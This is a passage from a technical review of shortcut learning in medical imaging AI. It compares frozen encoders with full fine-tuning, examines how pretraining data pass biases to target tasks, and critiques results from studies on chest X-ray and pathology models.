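| BMI | heart failure | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | heart failure | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | heart failure | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Age | age | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Sex | sex | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| BMI | BMI | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

### How much of the gain comes from freezing

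The main comparison for age is between the baseline scheme and the proposed one, which differ in three ways: the pretraining on public X-rays, the frozen encoder, and the training on pneumonia. In the row for age, these changes add 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06 respectively.

The total gain averages 0.216 across the five attributes. Public pretraining contributes 0.134 of this, freezing 0.052 and pneumonia training 0.030. Making the same changes in a different order might divide the gain differently. The researchers did not test the plain ImageNet encoder with only a final layer trained, so the effect of freezing without X-ray pretraining is unknown.

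Public pretraining helped most for race (0.18) and pacemakers (0.26), where the training sets had the fewest heart failure cases. A network pretrained only on photographs would struggle to learn to detect heart failure from 7 or 38 cases, even without a shortcut. Much of the gain probably came from better general chest X-ray features, which would also have helped on unskewed data.

The two middle columns show the effect of freezing most clearly, because their networks had the same pretraining and differed only in which layers the researchers trained on heart failure. Freezing raised AUROC by 0.13 for BMI and 0.07 for age, but by only 0.04 for race and 0.01 for both sex and pacemakers. The gain for sex was small even though sex is easy to detect on an X-ray and its skew was clearly harmful. But BMI is almost as easy to detect and had the largest gain, so the five results do not form a simple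 pattern.

The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals between 0.14 and 0.28 wide in the table's heart failure rows. Even for BMI, the interval with all layers trained (0.49 to 0.73) overlaps the interval with only the final layer trained (0.62 to 0.84). The difference could still be real, because the two networks classified the same patients and a paired comparison would be more sensitive. But Jabbour and colleagues report paired comparisons only between the baseline and the proposed scheme, where all five differences were significant.

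Freezing helped in all five comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect. It is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would give, because all five comparisons used the same 111 test patients. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test patients, though a second training run could give a different network. In the comparison of skewed and unskewed training, the network trained on sex-skewed data scored 0.66, which matches neither of the full fine-tuning scores for sex in the table (0.59 and 0.71). The paper does not report the starting weights for that comparison, so the discrepancy could come from the set-up or from variation between runs.

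### How much reliance remains

Public pretraining improved the diagnosis of heart failure more than freezing did, but freezing did more to lower the attribute scores. When added to public pretraining, freezing lowered the score for age from 0.79 to 0.77, for sex from 0.87 to 0.79, and for BMI from 0.81 to 0.74. Pretraining alone had lowered the age score by 0.02 and the sex score by 0.05, but did not lower the BMI score. In the sex experiment, freezing noticeably reduced how much the model tracked sex but barely improved its accuracy for heart failure.

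The pneumonia training lowered the attribute score for age by 0.04 but raised it by 0.05 for sex and 0.01 for BMI. The conference proceedings version of Jabbour and colleagues' paper describes the proposed scheme as consistently worse at predicting the attribute, which is less accurate than the preprint's wording. In the proceedings table, the proposed scheme scores lower than both schemes that trained all layers, but it scores lower than final-layer retraining without the pneumonia step only for age.

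Under the proposed scheme, the attribute scores are still between 0.73 and 0.84. The model trained on sex-skewed data ranks patients better by sex (0.84) than by heart failure (0.73). The age score of 0.73 is about as high as that of the network trained specifically to detect age in this cohort, although the two were tested on different patients.

Some of this tracking may be harmless, since signs of disease can become more common with age. The paper does not report the attribute score of a network trained on unskewed data, which would show how much tracking to expect without a shortcut. The score of 0.84 for sex seems difficult to explain as harmless, because it was measured among patients whose sex is unrelated to heart failure.

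The scores suggest that the final layer did learn part of the bias. This is more consistent with a weakly encoded shortcut than with Jabbour and colleagues' view that the layer has too little capacity to overfit to the bias.

### Unfreezing the encoder and training on both diseases

The four schemes leave out an important comparison with a network that has the same pneumonia training but then has all its layers fine-tuned on heart failure. The researchers test this network in the appendix. DenseNet-121 groups most of its layers into four dense blocks. The researchers started from the encoder trained on pneumonia and retrained the final layer alone, with the last one, two or three dense blocks, or with the whole encoder.

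AUROC for heart failure generally fell as the researchers unfroze more blocks. Because the pretraining was the same throughout, this is the best evidence in the study that freezing itself helps. The appendix shows the results only as a graph, so it is hard to say how much AUROC fell at each step.

For some attributes, performance rose again when the researchers unfroze the whole network. They suspect that a network with so many trainable weights needed longer to train. In one experiment, the fully unfrozen network did fit its training data more slowly than the network with three unfrozen blocks. It also had a larger gap between training and validation performance, which the researchers take as a sign that longer training would lead to more shortcut learning. That inference is doubtful if the validation data had the same skew as the training data, as it did in the main experiments. A shortcut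 would then work equally well on both, so the gap would more likely come from ordinary overfitting.

The best place to stop unfreezing may also depend on the shortcut. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, 2024) found that the visual complexity of a shortcut correlates with how deep in the network it appears and how much the model relies on it. A result for age or BMI may therefore not apply to a simpler feature, such as a text marker.

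Jabbour and colleagues also tried multitask learning, training one network to predict both pneumonia and heart failure by minimising the sum of the two losses. They hoped that training on pneumonia would push the shared encoder towards signs of disease. The proposed scheme scored higher than multitask learning in the experiments with age (0.84 against 0.76), sex (0.73 against 0.65) and BMI (0.78 against 0.70), and in two of three experiments with artificial shortcuts. In the other three cases, the two methods were within 0.02 of each other.

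In multitask learning, the skewed heart failure labels still influence the encoder, which can learn some features for pneumonia and others for the shortcut. Freezing the encoder before training on heart failure prevents this. It also helps hospitals that cannot share patient data, because a second hospital needs only the pretrained network, while multitask learning needs the images and labels for both diseases at once.

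### Artificial shortcuts from image filters

Discarding patients to skew the training set also changes other things about it, such as the number of heart failure cases. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem in another set of experiments by adding an artificial shortcut to the images. They blurred every X-ray slightly with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The strength of the filter depended on the diagnosis in the training data but not in the test data. The patients were the same whether or not the data were skewed.

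Real X-ray collections can contain similar cues. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts for predicting COVID-19.

The researchers used three pairs of filters and ranked the pairs by how well a separate network could distinguish the two filters in each. The table lists this detection score, followed by the AUROC for heart failure under each scheme. A network trained on unskewed images had an AUROC of 0.82 for heart failure.

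| Filter shortcut | AUROC for detecting the filter | ImageNet, all layers | Public X-rays, all layers | Public X-rays, final layer | Public X-rays and pneumonia, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the difficult filter, full fine-tuning after public pretraining did as well as the proposed scheme (0.83 against 0.82), and freezing without the pneumonia step did slightly worse (0.78). Full fine-tuning could also reach the accuracy of unskewed training, so the skew had done no clear harm and there was little for freezing to prevent.

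Freezing raised AUROC by 0.04 with the moderate filter and 0.06 with the easy one, and the pneumonia training added another 0.06 and 0.04. The proposed scheme still fell short of unskewed training by 0.08 and 0.13. It recovered a little over half of the AUROC that full fine-tuning after public pretraining had lost to the moderate filter, and a little under half of the loss from the easy one. Removing the skew from the data, where possible, would have helped more than freezing.

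The appendix lists filter widths that do not fit this ranking well: 0.3 and 0.4 for the difficult pair, 0.1 and 0.2 for the moderate pair, and 0.4 and 0.5 for the easy pair. If these widths are in pixels, the moderate pair's filters leave an image practically unchanged, because even at 0.2 each adjacent pixel has less than 0.001% of the central pixel's weight. The moderate pair should then be the hardest to tell apart, so the settings may be mislabelled or the widths may be in another unit. The results above do not depend on the widths, because the detection scores define the difficulty.

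### Errors in the filter results

The study also reports how well the heart failure predictions tracked the filter, but these figures appear to contain a copying error. In the preprint, the baseline's scores for the filter (0.82, 0.74 and 0.69) and their confidence intervals are identical to the proposed scheme's for heart failure. The version that Jabbour and colleagues prepared for the proceedings has the same duplicated row.

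Other attribute scores look doubtful too. After public pretraining and full fine-tuning, the predictions scored 0.81 for the difficult filter but 0.64 for the easy one. Networks trained to detect the filters had scored 0.73 for the difficult filter and 0.98 for the easy one. If the heart failure network had learned the easy filter as a shortcut, its score for that filter should be close to 0.98. According to the text, the proposed scheme's attribute scores are low except for the difficult filter, but the table shows no such exception (0.67 against 0.81).

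A table of significance tests has a similar problem. It implies that, with the difficult filter, the proposed scheme did worse than the baseline in 77% of resamples. Yet their AUROCs for heart failure were 0.82 and 0.62 respectively, with intervals that do not overlap. The test may have compared a different pair of networks from the one named in the caption.

These errors do not affect the experiments with age, sex and BMI, where the attribute scores are consistent with the text. In the filter experiments, only the heart failure scores can support a conclusion. They show that freezing improved accuracy when the shortcut was easy or moderate, but not how much it reduced reliance on the filter.

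### When the source task is skewed too

The proposed scheme assumes that pneumonia is unrelated to the attribute in the source data. To test how much this assumption matters, Jabbour and colleagues varied the correlation between pneumonia and the filter from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and kept heart failure perfectly matched to the filter in the target data.

With the moderate and easy filters, the proposed scheme still did better than the other three when the source task was slightly skewed, but its AUROC fell to nearly that of the baseline as the correlation approached −1 or 1. A strong negative correlation does as much damage as a strong positive one because the encoder learns to represent the filter in both cases, and the final layer can then reverse the sign of the weight to fit heart failure. With the difficult filter, the source skew made little difference, and every scheme except the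 baseline performed about equally well.

Many real source tasks may have too little skew in common attributes to do harm. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, no diagnostic label has a correlation above 0.24 with age, or above 0.07 in absolute value with sex. The researchers suggest that this may explain why pretraining on these datasets helped despite their skews. However, their experiment used only an artificial filter, so the level of skew that does harm could differ for age or sex.

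A low correlation in the source task also does not guarantee that the encoder ignores the attribute. Jabbour and colleagues expected a network trained on an unskewed source task not to learn features associated with the attribute. But in 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found substantial information about age, race and sex in the features of frozen networks trained to detect disease. The attribute scores of 0.73 to 0.84 in the 2020 experiment are easier to explain if its frozen encoder contained such information too.

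The 2020 study also examined only one attribute at a time, but a hospital's data may be skewed by several at once. The researchers also acknowledge that not all diseases share useful features. An unskewed source task, though safe, may be too different from the target task to support an accurate model.

### Later work by the same group

There appears to be no independent replication of the 2020 experiment. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2022), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues returned to diagnosing acute respiratory failure, but this time they aimed to improve diagnosis by combining X-rays with other patient data.

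The group's later work on shortcuts took a different approach from freezing. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) start from known concepts, chosen with domain knowledge, that the shortcut does not affect. A model that uses only these concepts would miss other information in the data that helps with the diagnosis, so their two methods also let it learn unknown concepts. They report that both methods reduced shortcut learning on two real-world datasets. This approach requires more prior knowledge than reusing a pretrained encoder, because somebody must identify concepts that are relevant to the disease and unaffected by the shortcut.

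## Experiments that change what the network was pretrained on

Jabbour and colleagues' scheme lost most of its advantage when they strongly skewed the pneumonia data used to train the encoder. A frozen encoder keeps whatever it learned from its source data, so freezing can either preserve a shortcut or keep one out. Four studies from 2022 to 2024 changed the source data and measured the effect on the target task, but only one compared a frozen encoder with full fine-tuning.

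### Photographs or medical scans as the source

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked whether pretraining on photographs makes a network more prone to shortcuts than pretraining on medical images. They compared two versions of ResNet50, a common image network, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a collection of about a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They fine-tuned both on small clinical datasets and did not test a frozen encoder, so the study varies only the pretraining data.

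The tasks were to find a lung mass on chest X-rays (248 images for training and validation), to find one on CT slices (500 images), and to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on X-rays (400 images). For the lung masses, the researchers added one of three artificial confounders:

- a small tag near the upper left corner, like the marks that imaging devices leave
- denoising, which removes the finest detail
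- Poisson noise, the grain that appears in low-dose images

They kept the denoising and the noise too weak to notice by eye. For atelectasis, the confounder was the patient's recorded gender.

In training, the confounder appeared in 0% to 100% of the images with disease. A separate test set reversed the link, so that every healthy image had the confounder. A network that relied entirely on the confounder would rate every healthy patient as more likely to have the disease than every sick one, giving an AUROC of 0. An AUROC below 0.5 on this test is therefore strong evidence of a shortcut.

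On CT scans with the tag, AUROC on the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 with ImageNet pretraining and to 0.22 with RadImageNet pretraining. When denoising was the shortcut, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet, but only from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet. Medical pretraining therefore protected against the denoising shortcut but gave little protection against the tag, where a score of 0.22 means that the model usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones.

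RadImageNet also did better on X-rays when the confounder was the tag, denoising or gender. The gap for gender was smaller, apparently about 0.12 on average, but statistically significant. The CT results deserve more weight because they come from 1,710 test images, while the X-ray test for lung masses had only 83, about 25 of them with a mass.

On test images with the same skew as the training data, the two networks performed about equally well. A hospital that tested them only on its own data would have had no reason to prefer RadImageNet. It might even have chosen ImageNet, which tended to give the higher AUROC across several medical tasks in Juodelyte's (2024) thesis, *From Cats to CTs*. The thesis also reports that the two kinds of pretraining led to different internal features, and that fine-tuning made those features more different.

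Networks trained from scratch seemed to resist the shortcuts on the lung mass X-rays, but mainly because they tended to predict the more common class, "no mass", whatever the image showed. On the CT data, where the classes were balanced, they deteriorated about as much as the ImageNet networks. So ImageNet pretraining may have failed to protect networks from shortcuts rather than made them more vulnerable.

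X-ray noise was an exception to the general pattern, because both pretrained networks relied heavily on it. On CT scans, RadImageNet again did better. The researchers suggest that RadImageNet failed on X-ray noise because it contains no X-rays, where noise appears as independent grain in each pixel rather than as the streaks seen on CT scans. But the lack of X-rays cannot be the full explanation, because RadImageNet still helped against the other three confounders on X-rays.

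RadImageNet's resistance to a tag or a denoising filter does not guarantee resistance to other image changes. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) kept the encoders frozen and trained only a final classifier on four diagnostic tasks. RadImageNet beat ImageNet on all four with the same ResNet50 design, but it came last or nearly last among the encoders when image intensity was changed. The comparison was uneven, because some of the other encoders' pipelines cancel most intensity changes before the image reaches the network.

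### Which image frequencies a network responds to

Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, looked to image frequencies for the cause of the gap. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes, such as the outline of the chest, while high-frequency waves carry edges and grain.

Their method first measures how strong each frequency is in an image X:

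P(ω) = ∫ |F(X)(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ, with φ running from 0 to 2π

Here F is the Fourier transform, which splits the image into waves of frequency ω and direction φ. For each frequency, the integral adds up the strength of the waves in all directions, which gives a curve of strength against frequency.

The researchers then apply the same formula to a map of a network's gradients instead of the image. The map records how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the curve now shows the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They call this the network's learning priority, although it doesn't measure the order in which the network learned things.

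For each artefact, they subtract the original image from the altered one and compute the curve of the difference. If their explanation is right, a network should pick up an artefact most readily when the two curves overlap.

The experiments used noise in CT scans and denoising in knee MRI scans, with 375 training images for each task. As in the earlier study, the artefact accompanied disease in the training images and health in the test images. Both artefacts lay mainly in the middle and high frequencies. The ImageNet network was most sensitive to those frequencies and did poorly on the reversed test. The RadImageNet network responded more to low frequencies and did better. The two networks again had similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

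Fine-tuning shifted the peaks towards higher frequencies but otherwise left the curves much as they were after pretraining. Lu and colleagues attribute this similarity to the early layers, which change little during fine-tuning. A fine-tuned network can therefore inherit some strengths and weaknesses from the source data even when none of its layers are frozen.

So far this is only a correlation between two pretrained networks and two artefacts. To test whether the frequencies cause the difference, the researchers edited the source images and pretrained again:

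1. They whitened RadImageNet, which means dividing each wave by its own strength so that all frequencies are equally strong. They then restored each image's original mean and contrast. This makes fine detail more prominent.
2. They removed the high frequencies from ImageNet, leaving blurred photographs.
3. They fine-tuned the new networks on the same clinical data and repeated the reversed test.

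The results reversed as predicted. The network pretrained on whitened RadImageNet learned the shortcut, and the one pretrained on blurred ImageNet was at least as robust as the original RadImageNet network. This is good evidence that the content of the source images matters, not only whether they are medical.

The ImageNet half of the experiment changed the task as well as the frequencies. Blurring made many of the 1,000 classes too similar to tell apart, so the researchers merged the classes into three: living things, artefacts and everything else. This much simpler task could also have affected what the network learned. The RadImageNet half did not need this change, so it is easier to interpret.

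In the earlier worked example, a final layer relied on the spurious feature once the encoder represented it strongly enough. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the pretraining data partly determine how strongly the encoder represents such a feature. Their explanation also implies that RadImageNet should protect less well against a low-frequency shortcut, such as a broad difference in brightness, but they did not test one. They leave patient gender, medical equipment and markers to future work. Like the first study, theirs varies the pretraining data but does not compare the results with those from a frozen encoder.

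### A bias planted in pretraining

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a bias in the source data, adapted the network to target data without that bias, and tested whether it remained. They ran the experiment both with the encoder frozen and with all layers trained.

In a linear classifier, a bias can survive because training does not change the weights in directions absent from the target data. Features become distorted for the same reason. If the classifier learned from the source data to respond to a yellow square, and no target image contains one, that response remains.

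For example, an encoder pretrained on a public X-ray archive might learn to treat text markers as a sign of disease. If a hospital's own training images had no markers, the model would pass every local test, then make errors when the hospital bought a scanner that adds markers.

In the main experiment, the researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. They pretrained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on these images and transferred it to several other image collections without yellow squares. They then added the square to test images and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. As a baseline, they used a network pretrained on clean ImageNet, because a square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture.

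| Target data | Encoder frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias persists | Bias persists, but less |
| Yellow squares spread evenly over the classes | Bias reduced but not removed | Bias removed |

Salman and colleagues report the error rates only in graphs, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. The advantage of full fine-tuning may be larger than the first row suggests. When they repeated the experiment with other network designs, the bias persisted in all of them with a frozen encoder, but every design except ResNet-18 was more resistant to it after full fine-tuning.

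Bias survived even when only a small share of the source images had the square, and the amount that survived did not depend on the size of that share. It would therefore be risky to assume that a rare artefact in a large pretraining set is harmless.

The usual argument for freezing assumes that the target data are skewed and the source data are not. In these experiments the source data are skewed and the target data are clean, so the argument instead favors training the encoder, which can unlearn the shortcut only if it is not frozen.

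Full fine-tuning did not always remove the bias, though. A second experiment trained networks to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. The biased source set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The target set had 2,500 of each group. After adaptation, networks pretrained on the biased set were still more sensitive to gender than networks pretrained on an unbiased one, whether the encoder was frozen or all layers were trained.

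Salman and colleagues do not explain why balanced data removed the effect of the yellow square but not that of gender. One possible reason is that the face experiment used the same source and target task. A network that already classifies faces correctly as old or young has few errors left to correct, so fine-tuning may change it little. Gender is also harder than a yellow square to separate from the signs of age in a face.

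Naturally occurring biases also transferred. In ImageNet, a chain-like pattern predicts the class "chainlink fence". When the researchers laid such a pattern over images from CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, networks adapted from ImageNet tended to put the images in one particular class. This happened with frozen encoders and with full fine-tuning, but not in networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

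### Overwriting a bias with target data

Salman and colleagues' face experiment used 10,000 target images, more than many clinical datasets contain. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much target data it takes to replace an inherited bias. They froze no layers in any experiment, so their study varies the source and target data but not the method of adaptation.

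In one study, researchers pretrained one network to recognise gender in CelebA and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 faces to predict 11 other attributes, such as earrings, and measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men. For seven attributes, the network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the others, but for the remaining four, bias depended on which pretrained network they used.

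An inherited bias was more likely to persist when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data and when gender was easier to detect than the attribute. Both conditions are plausible in medicine, where the signs of a disease can be subtle and a patient's sex is easy to detect on an X-ray. The amount of target data also mattered. The networks became equally biased after about 512 target images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

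The researchers next changed the balance of the target data, in which women originally made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. They raised this share in the training data by either selecting different faces or giving more weight to some of the existing ones. The table shows the results for a network pretrained without labels.

| Share of women among training faces with eye bags | AUROC, different faces | Extra false positives for men | AUROC, reweighted faces | Extra false positives for men |
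|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

A modest change thus removed much of the bias with little loss of accuracy. The loss may be even smaller than it appears, because the test faces kept the original skew and a network could still gain accuracy on them by using gender. The table does not show how much of the bias came from pretraining, because reducing the skew in the target data would also reduce bias in a network whose encoder was unbiased.

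Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. This explanation fits the experiment with evenly spread yellow squares, where only full fine-tuning removed the bias, but not the face experiment, where gender still mattered after full fine-tuning on balanced data. The source tasks may explain more of the difference. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to use gender as a sign of age, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognise gender but not to connect it with the target attribute.

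Overwriting, like any balancing of the data, depends on having enough target patients in whom the correlation does not hold. A hospital that freezes the encoder because it has too few of these patients will also struggle to tell whether the encoder was biased.

### Medical foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Studies of newer models have mostly compared different encoders instead of comparing freezing with full fine-tuning. Many are in pathology, where a common approach is to divide the image of a microscope slide into small tiles, pass each through a pretrained encoder, and train a small model on the resulting features. The spurious feature is usually the medical centre, because laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners.

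*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders and found that all of them strongly represent the medical centre each tile came from. Classification errors were also linked to the centre, as models confused tiles with tiles of another class from the same centre.

Larger pretraining sets seem to reduce shortcut learning but not eliminate it. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested how far biological features outweigh features of the medical centre in 20 encoders. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. Standardising the stains and correcting the features for the centre did not remove the loss of accuracy between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also tested 20 tile encoders and found that its measure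 of robustness closely tracked shortcut learning in the models built on them, so the choice of encoder matters for a hospital that intends to freeze it.

Another option is to repair the encoder before freezing it. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average score on Kömen and colleagues' benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, one encoder, Phikon-v2, grouped tiles by centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards, it grouped them by cancer and hardly at all by centre, even though the fine-tuning used no data from the five centres in the test.

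This kind of fine-tuning trains the encoder to ignore differences between laboratories, unlike fine-tuning on a skewed clinical task. It only partly fixed the problem for some models. Phikon, an older encoder, improved only from 0.01 to 0.24 on the dataset where it had done worst.

Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off with accuracy, and all ten models improved in the overall ranking. But on classification tasks with only a linear final layer, six models scored higher and four scored lower, and no score changed by more than 1.4 points. All four researchers are affiliated with Waiv, the company that released two of the repaired models, so an independent test would be useful.

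Researchers can also correct for scanner differences in the encoder's output. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a method that does this by training a small network on top of a frozen pathology encoder. AUROC for predicting a mutation in the EGFR gene rose from 0.738 to 0.768, and the variation linked to scanners fell by about two thirds. The method was tested within one group of patients, so the result does not show that the gain carries over to a new hospital. The review also warns that removing every difference between sites can remove signs of disease, since sites may differ in the patients they treat.

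*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on images paired with text. All six detected collapsed lungs less well when the patient had no chest drain. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) found that foundation models often use signs of one disease as a shortcut for another. They changed the training data, as Wang and Russakovsky did, by adding artificially edited X-rays, which improved AUROC by 1% to 11% on outside data for five of six diseases.

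In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder of MedCLIP, one of these image-and-text models, and trained a final layer to detect collapsed lungs. Its AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. They cite earlier work in which a DenseNet-121 trained on the same collection scored 0.940 and 0.770. MedCLIP's smaller gap could be due to freezing, but also to the networks' different designs and pretraining.

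The drain labels are another reason for caution. They came partly from software, and in three of five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined, a drain was visible although the image was labelled as having none. If they calculated each AUROC only among patients with the same drain label, as their breakdown of the test data suggests, the measure could also miss much of the shortcut, because a drain cannot help a model rank patients who all have one.

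## Inspecting trained networks for shortcuts

Test scores cannot show where in a network a shortcut arises. To find out, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on the features of intermediate layers, or examine which parts of an image the network draws information from. Both methods mainly measure what information the network encodes. Researchers still have to test the network's predictions to establish whether it relies on that information.

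### An attention head that responds to corner text

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them through attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the patches' features. ViT-Base/16, a widely used design, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. It divides an image into 196 patches and adds a summary token, whose features feed the final layer.

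Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 heads of a ViT-Base/16 that was pretrained on ImageNet and had no training on X-rays. They measured how narrowly each head focused the summary token's attention and how far away the patches it attended to most were. One head in layer 8, L8H10, put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, while no other head exceeded 12.4%. The patch contained text in the top left corner of an X-ray.

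They then ran 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through the network. For each image, they divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top left corner by its average attention to the 36 central patches. They classed an image as affected if this ratio was above 2, and 123 of the 200 images met that threshold. The label describes only where one head attends, so an affected image may not contain text, and the diagnosis may not depend on the corner.

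The figure of 34.6% appears to come from the first X-ray Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined. In the affected images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention on average, roughly three times what they would receive if attention were spread evenly. They also emphasise that the ratios of the affected and unaffected images do not overlap, but this is guaranteed because the two groups were separated by a cut-off at 2.

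Editing the images showed more clearly that the corner's content influences the head. When the researchers painted over the corner with plausible texture, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the centre rose by an average of 52% in affected images and hardly changed in the others. The head may respond to any sharp contrast in the corner, since a plain grey patch there also drew attention. The researchers found similar behaviour in 79% of 200 NIH X-rays, and similar heads in two other transformers.

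### What fine-tuning did to the head

Muhumuza and Kalenzi next fine-tuned the network on 200 X-rays and measured the head's attention again.

| Layers trained | Affected images, of 200 | Still affected, of the original 123 | Average corner-to-centre ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | – | 35.6 |
| Last two and final layer | 122 | 122 (99.2%) | 34.8 |
| All 12 and final layer | 125 | 121 (98.4%) | 29.2 |

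Training only the last two layers should not have changed the attention in layer 8 at all, because a head's attention depends only on its own layer and earlier ones, and these were all frozen. The small change in the table therefore suggests some unreported difference between the runs.

Full fine-tuning could have changed the head, but the training was light, with only 15 passes through 200 images and a small learning rate that was even smaller in the earlier layers. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, because two more images were affected than before. However, the average ratio fell by 18%. The experiment shows that light fine-tuning left the inherited behaviour mostly intact, but it gives no reason to prefer either method of adaptation.

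Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that the head persists because corner text predicts disease in the training data, so the loss never penalises attention to it. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that the decisive experiment would be to fine-tune the network on matched sets of X-rays with and without the text.

### Attention and the final prediction

To see whether the head affects diagnoses, the researchers switched it off in a ViT classifier already fine-tuned on CheXpert. This changed the predicted diagnosis for 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the others. It changed almost nothing in a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia. Switching off three heads at once in the CheXpert classifier changed the predicted diagnosis for 9.8% of affected images and 11.7% of the others.

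Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information about the text, so removing a few heads makes no difference. This is possible, but a classifier that ignored the text would give the same results. The experiment with three heads cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers chose the two additional heads for their narrow focus and do not show that either attends to corner text.

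Muhumuza and Kalenzi report only how the head's attention changed after they painted over the corner of the X-rays, so the effect on the final prediction remains unknown. They could have tested reliance on the corner more directly by comparing the predicted diagnoses for the original and edited X-rays, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with swapped markers.

Attention weights show how much a head draws from each patch, but not what it extracts or whether later layers use it. By layer 8, each patch's features also contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a head that attends to a corner patch may also be drawing on content from outside the corner.

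### The depth at which shortcuts appear

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) used artificial shortcuts to test how deep in a network a shortcut becomes detectable. They trained ResNet-18 networks to find collapsed lungs in CheXpert X-rays. Every training image of a collapsed lung had either faint noise across it or a small square in a fixed or random position.

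After training, the researchers froze each network and attached probes to its intermediate layers. Each probe averages a layer's features over the whole image and passes the result through one linear layer trained to predict the diagnosis. If p is the probability that the probe assigns to disease, the probe's confidence is |p − 0.5|, which ranges from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 0.5 (certainty).

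The probes on the skewed networks were more confident than those on a network trained on clean images. With noise, the excess was already extreme in the earliest layers, while with either kind of square it became large only in later layers. Boland and colleagues attribute this difference to complexity, since a network needs little processing to detect noise but more to recognise a shape.

The probe's design may also contribute. An early layer of a ResNet-18 has features at more than 3,000 positions in the image, compared with 49 in the last convolutional layer. Averaging over all positions preserves a signal that is present everywhere but dilutes one that occupies only a few. The probe could therefore miss a square that an early layer encodes.

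A probe's high confidence at an early layer also does not show that the network relies on that layer for its shortcut. Boland and colleagues presumably fitted the probes on the same skewed images as the network. A probe could then use noise in the early features even if the network's final layer did not.

### Training the middle layers against a teacher

Boland and colleagues used the probes to reduce reliance as well as to locate shortcuts. They first trained a "specialist teacher" on a clean, balanced 20% of the data, or nearly 600 X-rays. They then trained a student network on the remaining images, which contained the shortcut, with the loss

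cross-entropy on the diagnosis + Σᵢ KL(student's probe i, teacher's probe i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's. The researchers summed this divergence over selected intermediate layers and the final output. This penalizes a student that becomes confident in early layers because of noise, since the teacher is still uncertain at that depth. After each pass through the data, the researchers froze the student and refitted its probes.

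The shortcut was equally common in test images with and without disease. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, the gap in sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs detected) between images with and without the shortcut.

| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Teacher guides output only | Teacher guides output and five layers | Trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.49 (1.00) | 0.61 (0.83) | 0.69 (0.38) | 0.71 (0.13) |
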